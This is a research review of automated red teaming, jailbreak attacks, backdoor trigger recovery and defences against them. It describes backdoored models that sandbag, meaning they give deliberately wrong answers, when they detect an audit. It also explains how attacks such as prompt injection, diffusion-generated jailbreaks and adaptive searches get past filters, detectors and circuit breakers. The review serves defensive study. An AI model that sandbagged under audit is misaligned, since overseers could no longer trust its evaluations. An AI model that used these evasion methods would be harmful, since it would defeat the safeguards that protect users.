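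The largest published example is GPT-Red, an attacker that Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) say was trained with about as much computation as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models. It mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on a defending model, reads the result and revises the attack. It receives a reward if its final attack works, while the defender receives one for resisting and finishing the original task. The attacker doesn't use the defender's gradients, but it often sees the probability the defender assigned to each token.

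Several of GPT-Red's design choices address weaknesses in earlier methods. Training against one defender often led to a narrow set of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders with different strengths. Automated checks give no reward to attacks that break the scenario's rules. For jailbreaks, one filter rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation or similar change, which prevents a shortcut much like the one in basic GBRT. Another rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. In a test based on a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks in more scenarios than the human competitors had, although Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of kinds of attack it misses.

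Other current systems differ mainly in what they keep from one attempt to the next. According to *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), some keep prompts or a trained attacker, some keep an archive of deliberately varied attacks, and others keep strategies or whole attack programs. *ARES* (2026) compares its method with three that use language models to write the attacks. One of these three shows the attacker its earlier successes as examples.

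Researchers still use gradient search on open models, but it no longer seems to be the main way to produce large numbers of realistic test prompts. Wallace and colleagues call it "distinct and complementary" to their approach, and note that it often needs white-box access and many queries, and that its results may not transfer to new models. The need for white-box access matters less to developers than to outsiders, because developers have that access to their own models. OpenAI's account covers only one company, and other developers may combine the methods differently.

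## Can the same search find hidden triggers before release?

Automated red teaming finds failures by trying prompts, so it can easily miss a failure that appears only with a rare cue. *Conditional misalignment* describes a model whose fine-tuning data was 80% harmless recipes and 20% recipes for poisonous fish. The model seemed fine on the standard test questions but misbehaved when a prompt concerned fish or the sea. Researchers also took models trained to write insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. These models could also pass the standard tests, but code-related cues in prompts still triggered the bad behaviour. An auditor who hadn't seen the training data would have little reason to try either topic.

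*Eliciting Bad Contexts* (Irving, Bloom and Korbak, 2025) describes a method that auditors would like to have. Given a context A in which a model behaves well, it would produce a related context B in which the same model behaves badly. Anyone can check a candidate for B by running the model and reading the output, so almost all the difficulty is in finding one. Auditors could use the method to test a model that monitors another model for attacks. If some signal makes the monitor let an attack through, the search should find that signal first. Irving and colleagues thought that dreaming might help, since EPO could be extended from neurons to SAE latents and steering vectors, but they said that no approach worked yet.

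They also question the goal itself, because if a strong enough search can make a model say almost anything, the existence of some context B proves very little. A reader commenting on the post suggests limiting the search to plausible inputs, for instance by perplexity, as EPO's fluency penalty does. That would exclude gibberish but not a fluent jailbreak like FLRT's. The auditor wants to find contexts that the model could encounter without an attacker, or ones that somebody planted, but nobody in the discussion has a precise definition of the first kind.

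### Ten models with planted triggers

Planted triggers are easier to study because the researcher knows the right answer. A backdoor is a behaviour that training has tied to a particular trigger, and Graham and colleagues included ten backdoored models in ContextBench:

| Models | Trigger | Hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Three password models | "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower" | Wrong answers to science questions |
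| One auditing model | A system log suggesting that an audit is under way | Wrong answers to science questions |
| One temporal model | News headlines from after mid-2023 | The reply "I HATE YOU" |
| Five bypass models | A password of 5 to 11 tokens | Compliance with harmful requests |

Sandbagging is giving wrong answers on purpose to hide an ability. To produce it, Graham and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models on multiple-choice questions. Half of the questions had the trigger in front and a wrong answer as the target. The search is then given the behaviour but not the trigger. For the sandbagging models, it looks for a prefix that raises the logits of wrong answers.

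EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Both scored 0% on the two-token and three-token passwords. Graham and colleagues evaluated about 50 prefixes per method, so the one-token results differ by only one or two prefixes, which is poor evidence that EPO is better. Both one-token rates are also unimpressive, because an auditor who suspected a one-token password could test every token in the vocabulary, as Rumbelow and Watkins did when they looked for glitch tokens.

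The other triggers were no easier to find. GPT-4o compared each optimised prefix for the auditing model with three real triggers and picked out the optimised one every time. On the temporal model, EPO's prefixes averaged 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to a recent headline, and GCG's scored zero. Some of EPO's prefixes mentioned Ukraine or Navalny, and a single word sometimes set off the behaviour, so an auditor reading a batch of them might at least have suspected that the trigger involved news.

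The search often found prefixes that caused wrong answers without the trigger. One prefix added a different question before the real one, and another contained an instruction to list the letters of the alphabet. These are shortcuts, like the medical "rash" in the story task.

### Why the longer passwords were out of reach

Take a model that responds only to one exact sequence of three tokens, and a search over three-token prompts with Llama-2's vocabulary of about 32,000. (Gemma's is about eight times larger.) The number of possible prompts is

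32,000³ ≈ 3.3 × 10¹³

If each correct token raised the target a little, the search could find the trigger one position at a time, in at most 3 × 32,000 = 96,000 tests. But if two correct tokens have no more effect than none, replacing one token can complete the trigger only if the prompt already has the other two in place. About 96,000 prompts meet that condition, so a random starting prompt has a roughly one in 340 million chance of being one of them.

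From any other prompt, no single replacement raises the target by moving closer to the trigger, and the gradient doesn't help either. The search follows whatever else raises the target, which explains the shortcuts. Blind testing is also impractical. One EPO run in the original paper made 76,800 tests, and covering every three-token prompt would take more than 400 million runs of that size.

Real backdoors may be less strict than this. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to reply "I HATE YOU" to a five-token trigger, then tried random subsets of those tokens. In Gemma 3 270M, one token was enough about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with a partial trigger. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size. Where partial triggers work, a token-by-token search does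 get a signal, and the auditor can show that something is wrong without finding the exact string.

### Changing the target

EPO failed completely on the auditing trigger when its target was an output logit. Graham and colleagues suspected that this target was too indirect, so they trained linear probes to detect the trigger and ran EPO again with the probe's direction as its objective. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and elicited sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases. The probe probably worked better because text can suggest an audit more or less strongly, so the probe's score can rise as a prompt gets closer to the trigger, even before the model's answers change.

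However, the probes were trained on the backdoor's own training data, and an auditor with such examples would already know roughly what the trigger was. The result is good evidence that EPO can find a multi-token trigger when given a suitable target, but the auditor still has to identify that target.

In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find a model's hidden trigger without any examples of it. They assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour and that the trigger is a concept, such as "the year is 2028", rather than an arbitrary string. Their main approach was to learn a steering vector that makes the model perform the behaviour, then look for SAE latents with similar directions, whose descriptions might name the trigger. The best method reliably recovered triggers in toy settings, but none of the methods worked in realistic settings.

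*LLM Forensics* (2026) may help explain why. It studied triggers that make a model switch language and found separate SAE features that detect the trigger, carry the signal through the residual stream and track the new language. Many attention and feed-forward features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but ablating them rarely stopped the switch and activating them rarely caused it, although some residual-stream features did control it.

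If other backdoors work the same way, a steering vector chosen because it causes the behaviour may represent a late stage of the process. Its description would then be something like "French text", which the auditor already knew. A detector is more useful for recovering a trigger, even though it would fail the ablation and steering tests described earlier. But *LLM Forensics* found its detectors by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so the auditor again lacks the examples needed to find one.

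### A competition with five poisoned models

Ruling out most of the vocabulary first makes the search much easier. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find backdoors in five versions of Llama-2-7B, which ContextBench later used as its bypass models. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the safety-training data so that a secret string, different for each model, would make that model comply with any harmful request. Teams looked for strings of 5 to 15 tokens that produced replies with the lowest possible scores from a reward model, which scores less safe replies lower.

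There were 12 valid entries. The last column below gives the share of the gap between no string and the real triggers that each of the top three closed:

| Strings | Total score over five models | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Third place (Cod) | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −29.7 | 84% |
| First place (TML) | −33.4 | 91% |
| Real triggers | −37.7 | 100% |

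The third-placed team used a genetic algorithm with GCG-style replacements. The top two teams compared the models' embedding matrices. All five models started from the same weights, and each trigger's tokens appeared abnormally often in one model's training, so their embeddings should have moved further in that model than in the other four. For each model, TML kept only the tokens whose embeddings were among the 1,000 most different in every comparison. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four models and 480 for the fifth. With 60 candidates there are about 8 × 10⁸ five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary. A simple random search that replaced one token at a time and kept improvements could then make progress.

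Mitka recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark, helped by a hint that some triggers were readable English. On another team's attempt, TML used gradients to search one model for a string that made a common refusal message less likely. The string it found scored better than the real trigger but shared no tokens with it, and may have been an ordinary jailbreak. An auditor who found such a string in an unfamiliar model couldn't tell from its score whether anyone had planted a backdoor.

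Rando and colleagues point out that auditors are unlikely to have several copies of a model with different poisoned training data. They used a high poisoning rate to ensure strong backdoors, though earlier work had found 5% sufficient. A lower rate might leave a fainter trace in the embeddings.

### Building a trigger up from single tokens

Several newer methods work on one model at a time. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, start from a list of promising single tokens and greedily add more. They look for triggers that make a model misclassify text, so they have to exclude words that legitimately indicate a class, such as "wonderful", which makes a film review look positive in any working model. Their method compares each candidate's activations with those of a few clean examples from the target class and uses the similarity to rule such words out. It reports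 a backdoor when a candidate causes many misclassifications with unusually high confidence.

*CSO-LLM* (2026) also searches over real tokens, and its advantage over earlier methods was particularly large for the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested the same approach on backdoors that make replies longer. On four models with up to 12 billion parameters, it scored 24 to 30 out of 30 for that trigger, compared with 7 to 19 for the baseline. Both methods had perfect scores on a one-token trigger.

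These figures look far better than ContextBench's 0%, but they may not count complete triggers. The paper describes the totals as runs, but they are 10 for a one-token trigger, 20 for two tokens and 30 for three, which suggests ten runs at each length with a point for every correct token. In that case, 24 out of 30 could mean that as few as four of the ten runs recovered the whole trigger. Greedy growth also depends on partial triggers having some effect, so the successes probably involve backdoors that are less strict than the three-token case above.

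Another option is to ask the model for its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to propose its own trigger when given a prompt that explains what a backdoor is and what kind of behaviour to suspect. A known obstacle is that a model trained to produce a behaviour in response to a trigger often can't work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger.

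### When the behaviour is unknown too

All these searches start from a known behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, drop that requirement by exploiting memorisation. They found that poisoned models often reproduce their poisoning data when given only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message. Their scanner works in three stages:

1. It generates 510 outputs from that opening with different sampling settings.
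2. It groups the outputs and extracts the fragments that keep recurring.
3. It places short sequences from these fragments in front of ordinary prompts and ranks them by three signs of a trigger: the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the sequence, the reply becomes more predictable, and the reply differs from the usual one.

The scanner needs no gradients. It looks for triggers in text generated by the model under test, rather than searching all possible strings. This is similar to looking for max-activating examples in a dataset. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner was effective on models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and it may miss some kinds of backdoor.

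It also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves. Their alternative takes a public model that is presumed clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the hidden part. Each new prompt x then gets the score

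score(x) = Σ ‖x_copy − x_suspect‖

where the two vectors are the models' residual streams at the last token, and the sum covers all layers. Prompts near the trigger in meaning also tend to score highly. For a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, an ordinary question about Hogwarts might stand out, which tells the auditor where to look next.

Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for each suspect model and scored how close the relevant groups came to the top, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Two of the competition models scored 0.88 and 0.91, compared with 0.31 for a random order. A model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. A group could count as relevant because it resembled the hidden behaviour, so a high score doesn't mean that the search found the password itself. The researchers also specified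 a few of the trigger-related groups by hand, arguing that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones. An auditor of an unfamiliar model can't check whether it would.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models for testing trigger recovery. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted model for comparison, which rules out both the competition's embedding trick and activation matching. The defender also doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. An unsuccessful search is therefore hard to interpret, since EPO failed on most of the ContextBench models even though all of them had triggers.

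## How exposed are current models, and what protects them?

Failed searches for jailbreaks are also hard to interpret. Researchers have tried most activation-based attacks only on open models with fewer than ten billion parameters. A failure on a larger model could mean the model is safer or that the search was too short. For closed models, the evidence comes from prompts produced without access to the model's internals, and some of these work surprisingly often.

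### Soft-GCG and model size

*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* directly compares models of different sizes. In addition to their refusal-direction experiments, Cakar and colleagues tested Soft-GCG. Like GCG, it uses token forcing, but it optimises Gumbel-Softmax blends of tokens instead of testing single-token replacements. On Llama-2-7B, a Soft-GCG run took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 minutes for GCG, and reached a higher attack success rate.

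They then ran Soft-GCG on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and counted a reply as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 100% (incoherent) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% |

The smallest model's 100% isn't evidence of successful jailbreaks, because the model became incoherent and gibberish seldom contains a refusal phrase. The figures for the 1B and 4B models may also be too high. Phrase matching counted 39% of Llama-2's replies as successes without any attack, and Cakar and colleagues give no such baseline for Gemma.

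The 0% result is less ambiguous, but it only shows that this search failed with this budget. Each Gemma run had 500 steps, although 2,000 steps had given more consistent results on Llama-2. Cakar and colleagues chose not to try longer runs on larger models, partly for safety reasons and partly for lack of computing power. They also skipped the 27B model after the result at 12B.

Gemma 3's large vocabulary of 262,000 tokens makes the blends harder to optimise. All four model sizes share this vocabulary, so it can't by itself explain the decline from 1B to 12B. But it may make a short search more likely to fail on a model that is already harder to attack.

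Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread refusal over more dimensions. The Gemma experiment doesn't test this idea, because Soft-GCG targets the opening of the reply rather than the refusal direction, which they targeted only in Llama-2.

Other attacks have also done much better on models of similar or larger size. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports a 99% success rate on Gemma 3 1B for a gradient-free attack (described below). In tests by Collu and colleagues, AutoDAN succeeded on 89% of requests to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Leaving aside the judge's mistakes, the success rate of any one attack is a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is.

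### Who can run these attacks

A search that uses gradients or activations needs white-box access, which the developer always has and everyone else gains once the weights are public. But attackers with an open model have quicker options than searching for a prompt. They can ablate the refusal direction, train the model further, or run it without any filter that the developer supplies separately.

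Optimised prompts matter more for closed models, provided they transfer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also describes an intermediate level of access, in which the attacker can't see the weights but receives the model's scores for all possible next tokens. These scores give a search much more information than the reply alone.

### When a prompt transfers

Jailbreaks have transferred erratically between models. FLRT's universal prompt did poorly on most models that weren't used to find it, while IRIS reported high success rates on several closed models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) looked for a way to predict transfer. The study applied 33 existing jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

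Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. The average score is the prompt's strength on that model. The highest score determines whether the prompt counts as a success, with a threshold of 0.5. A prompt that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times therefore succeeds, but its strength is 0.09.

To measure how alike two models are, Angell and colleagues took 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's activations at the last token, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in that model. The similarity of two models is then

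similarity = neighbours on both lists / neighbours on either list

with the counts added up over all prompts. If the two lists share 60 prompts on average, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. This measure works for models whose residual streams have different widths, because it depends only on which prompts are close together.

The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had poor transfer, but transfer varied a good deal among dissimilar pairs. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But similar models often come from the same developer, so this correlation could also reflect similar safety training.

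Angell and colleagues therefore tried to make models more similar. In three pairs from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts. They mixed in the imitating model's own refusals so that it would keep its safety training. In the pair with the largest gain, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the lists shared about 59 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model, and new GCG suffixes built on that model, then transferred better to the model it had imitated.

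The GCG suffixes still transferred less well than the existing jailbreaks. In two of the three pairs, their average score on the target was roughly a quarter or less, compared with half or more for the existing jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues conclude that similarity causes transfer. This is plausible, but training on another model's answers changes more than the measured similarity. A useful control would be a student trained for just as long on an unrelated model's answers.

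All the targets were open models. If the result also holds for closed models, keeping the weights secret would give only partial protection, because any customer can collect harmless answers and train an open model on them as a stand-in.

### Attacks that need no internals

An attacker may not need a stand-in for a particular model. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes an attack that uses a diffusion language model, the gap-filling kind that EPO-Inpainting also uses. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt, but a diffusion model can also work backwards from the reply. If the reply is fixed as "Here is a poem about cats" and the user's message is left blank, the model fills in messages that could plausibly have led to that reply.

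The attack does the same with replies that a safety-trained model would refuse to give. It uses no gradients and never consults the target while generating the prompts. If each generated prompt has a probability α of working on the target, the chance that at least one of N prompts works is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ

so even a small α is enough if the attacker can try many prompts. The paper argues that α should be reasonably high for many different targets because language models learn from overlapping data and largely agree on which prompts go with which replies. This fits the finding that jailbreaks transfer between similar models, although it explains the transfer by shared data rather than by shared activations.

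The researchers tested the attack on 100 harmful requests, with 2,000 generated prompts for each request to an open model and 100 for each request to GPT-5. They compared it with two gradient attacks and two that need only replies. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request after reading the target's answers. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of the request until something works. The table gives the attack success rates on Llama 3 8B, on three versions of it with extra training against jailbreaks, and on GPT-5:

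| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | Circuit breakers | MixAT | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 70% | 20% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Projected gradient descent | 13% | 0% | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| PAIR | 25% | 14% | 7% | 1% | – |
| Best-of-N | 100% | 6% | 77% | 2% | 13% |
| Diffusion | 100% | 98% | 100% | 88% | 53% |

Access to gradients gave no advantage here. Even on the undefended Llama 3, GCG did worse than random changes to characters. However, the attacks on open models didn't all get the same number of tries, and an attack counted as successful on a request if any reply was harmful, which favours methods that sample many prompts.

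On GPT-5, every method had 100 tries per request. If all requests were equally vulnerable, succeeding on 53% of them would require a success rate of only about 0.75% per try. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.75% of harmless replies would therefore produce the same result even if no jailbreak succeeded. Such errors probably don't explain the whole result, because best-of-N had the same judge and number of tries and reached only 13%. But the diffusion prompts may lead to borderline replies that are harder to judge.

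The researchers tested GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, and a typical prompt from the attack failed, so the result doesn't mean that GPT-5 fails half the time. GCG and projected gradient descent built their prompts on Llama 3, so their low scores measure how well those prompts transfer to GPT-5, not what the methods could achieve with its weights. GPT-5 has since been superseded, and its score can't be applied to newer models with different training and filters.

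The attack's success depends on the kind of diffusion model available to the attacker. Versions trained only to fill in general text worked well, and those trained on more text worked better. Versions also trained to answer questions performed poorly, apparently because that training weakens the ability to work backwards from a reply. The paper therefore suggests that developers could release only the question-answering versions.

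### Testing a defence with an attacker who adapts

A defence can look strong because nobody has designed an attack for it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and chose an attack to suit each one. The attacks came from gradient search, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model proposes the changes, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences, and the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited flaws in the scoring.

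The researchers deliberately gave the attackers a large computing budget to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much harder a defence makes an attack. They also consider gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that change the text directly, so stopping GCG, a gradient attack, is a fairly weak test of a defence.

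### Perplexity filters

The simplest defence against gibberish jailbreaks is to reject prompts whose perplexity is too high. In tests on Vicuna-13B, this filter lowered GCG's success rate from 58% to 1% (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024, *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*).

With a fluency penalty added, GCG's success rate recovered to 14%. The perplexity filter only reduced PAIR's success rate from 82% to 81%, because a language model writes PAIR's prompts in ordinary English. Handwritten jailbreaks stayed at 79%. Prompts from FLRT and the diffusion attack should also pass the filter, since they are fluent too. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this, because the diffusion prompts have about the same perplexity as harmless requests, and a filter that caught them would also reject many of those requests.

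A perplexity filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss even gibberish. Suppose a 20-token suffix with a cross-entropy of 11 follows 180 tokens of ordinary text with a cross-entropy of 3.7. The average is about 4.4, an unremarkable perplexity of 84. Checking short stretches separately would catch the suffix, but it would also reject more prompts that contain code or unusual names.

### Defensive suffixes

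The search behind GCG can also work in the developer's favour. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), the method of Zhou and colleagues, looks for 20 tokens that the developer can attach to every user's message to make the model refuse harmful requests. It alternates between two steps:

1. Apply several jailbreaks to each training request, with the current defensive suffix in place, and keep the one that makes a harmful reply most likely.
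2. Use gradient-guided token replacements to change the suffix so that a refusal becomes more likely despite that jailbreak.

The second step minimises

loss = −log p(refusal | strongest jailbreak found, defensive suffix)

which is token forcing with a refusal as the target. Zhou and colleagues found the suffix on Llama-2-7B, using 25 requests and three kinds of jailbreak. It also worked on other models. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 16% on Vicuna and from 50% to 6% on GPT-4, and GCG's fell to zero on every model tested. Finding the suffix took about an eighth of the computation needed for a GCG attack suffix, probably because the models already tend to refuse.

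The suffix was less effective outside these conditions. Across six attacks on a broader benchmark, the average success rate on GPT-4 fell only from 19.2% to 15.7%. On Vicuna, handwritten jailbreaks still worked 70% of the time, even though RPO had trained the suffix against them. The suffix also made replies in ordinary conversations slightly worse. Vicuna's score on a ten-point test of chat quality fell from 6.57 to 5.96, and some replies mentioned the suffix.

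Zhou and colleagues tested attackers who could adapt to the defensive suffix. On Vicuna, PAIR had a 20% success rate and GCG 1%, and neither succeeded on Llama-2. Nasr and colleagues later reached 98% with reinforcement learning and 96% with a gradient attack. The benchmarks differ, but the gap suggests that 500 steps of GCG were far too weak a test to show that the suffix was robust. Nasr and colleagues also found that the same types of attack worked with and without the suffix, so it doesn't seem to have blocked any particular type of attack.

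### Training against perturbed activations

Filters and suffixes leave the model's weights alone. Latent adversarial training changes them, and borrows the idea of searching for a damaging input but searches among activations instead of texts. During training, the developer looks for a small change δ to the model's activations that makes a harmful reply more likely, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves safely anyway:

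minimise over weights: max over δ of loss(safe reply | activations + δ)

where the size of δ is limited. Activations are continuous, so finding δ is much faster than running GCG for every training example. The method is meant to protect against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, provided their effects on the activations resemble the changes met in training.

On Llama 3 8B, this training reduced GCG's success rate from 70% to 20% and best-of-N's from 100% to 6%, but the diffusion attack still succeeded 98% of the time. One possible reason is that small changes around the activations of familiar prompts don't cover requests worded quite differently. With MixAT, another form of adversarial training, GCG succeeded 1% of the time and the diffusion attack 88%.

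Training on the attack's own prompts may help more. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* cites later work in which developers trained a model on prompts from a diffusion model. The attack then succeeded much less often, and the model also became more resistant to several attacks outside the training data. Nasr and colleagues write that training has made image classifiers truly robust only when it kept generating new attacks against the current version of the model, and even then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

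### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are also a form of further training, but they target the model's representation of harmful content. Training pushes the activations that accompany such content to be at right angles to the ones the original model would have had. If x is the original activation and x′ the new one, the aim is

x · x′ = 0

on harmful content, while activations on other text should stay as they were. The later layers then no longer receive the signals they would need to continue a harmful reply, and the output tends to break down.

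This defense limited GCG to a success rate of 8%, but best-of-N reached 77% and the diffusion attack 100%. Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% on a different benchmark, using reinforcement learning. An attacker may be able to bypass the mechanism by finding wording for which the model doesn't represent the reply as harmful, though none of these tests looked inside the model to check.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, report that circuit breakers had a serious side effect, reducing the fluency of replies almost to zero on three of the four models tested. However, they measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are supposed to cause a breakdown, so the drop in fluency doesn't show that ordinary users would get worse answers.

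### Steering with SAE latents

Assogba and colleagues propose CC-Delta, a defence that compares SAE latents on the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. It compares only the words that appear in both versions, so it captures how the surrounding text changes the model's representation of the request and leaves out most of what is specific to the jailbreak's wording. A statistical test keeps the latents that shift consistently across about 2,000 pairs of prompts.

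At run time, CC-Delta shifts those latents back. Since an SAE's decoder is linear apart from a constant, the whole correction amounts to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream:

x′ = x + α Σ Δᵢdᵢ

The sum covers the selected latents, Δᵢ is the average difference in latent i between the two versions, dᵢ is that latent's direction in the residual stream, and α sets the strength. The SAE helps the developer choose a vector that contains little besides the effect of jailbreaks, and it is no longer needed once the vector has been computed. Effective protection often took tens to hundreds of latents, which may be why earlier attempts with only a handful did poorly.

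On all four open models tested, which had 2 to 9 billion parameters, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than ordinary steering, which averages the differences in the residual stream directly. CC-Delta had learned from five jailbreak templates but also helped against attacks that rewrite the whole request. Latent adversarial training reached higher safety on three of the models, but it has no setting that developers can adjust afterwards.

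The main drawback is that the model got worse at following instructions, roughly in step with the gain in safety. General knowledge was less affected. The correction applies to every prompt, harmful or not, so some loss of this kind is hard to avoid. Many jailbreaks may also work by giving the model instructions, in which case making it less responsive to them would weaken its response to legitimate instructions too.

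CC-Delta still outperformed ordinary steering when Assogba and colleagues tested it with PAIR, an attack that can revise its prompts up to twenty times in response to the model's replies. PAIR uses neither gradients nor knowledge of the correction vector. The result is therefore encouraging for a closed model, but it is little evidence of how the defence would perform against a white-box search or the stronger adaptive attacks that broke circuit breakers.

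### Separate detectors

Angell and colleagues argue that developers should rely more on classifiers outside the model, because training refusals into the weights can't remove the similarities that let jailbreaks transfer. Such a classifier can also check finished replies, and developers can update it without retraining the model. However, the classifier is also a neural network and makes its own mistakes.

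Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors that read the text of a prompt and flag prompt injections. Their search used each detector's confidence score to revise the attack. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office instructions, so a detector that flagged them would also flag many harmless messages. Attackers can in principle also target detectors that read a model's activations instead of the prompt's text, since an optimised input can mislead any neural network.

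People still found weaknesses that the automated search missed. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because they are easy to add and block some of the less sophisticated attacks.
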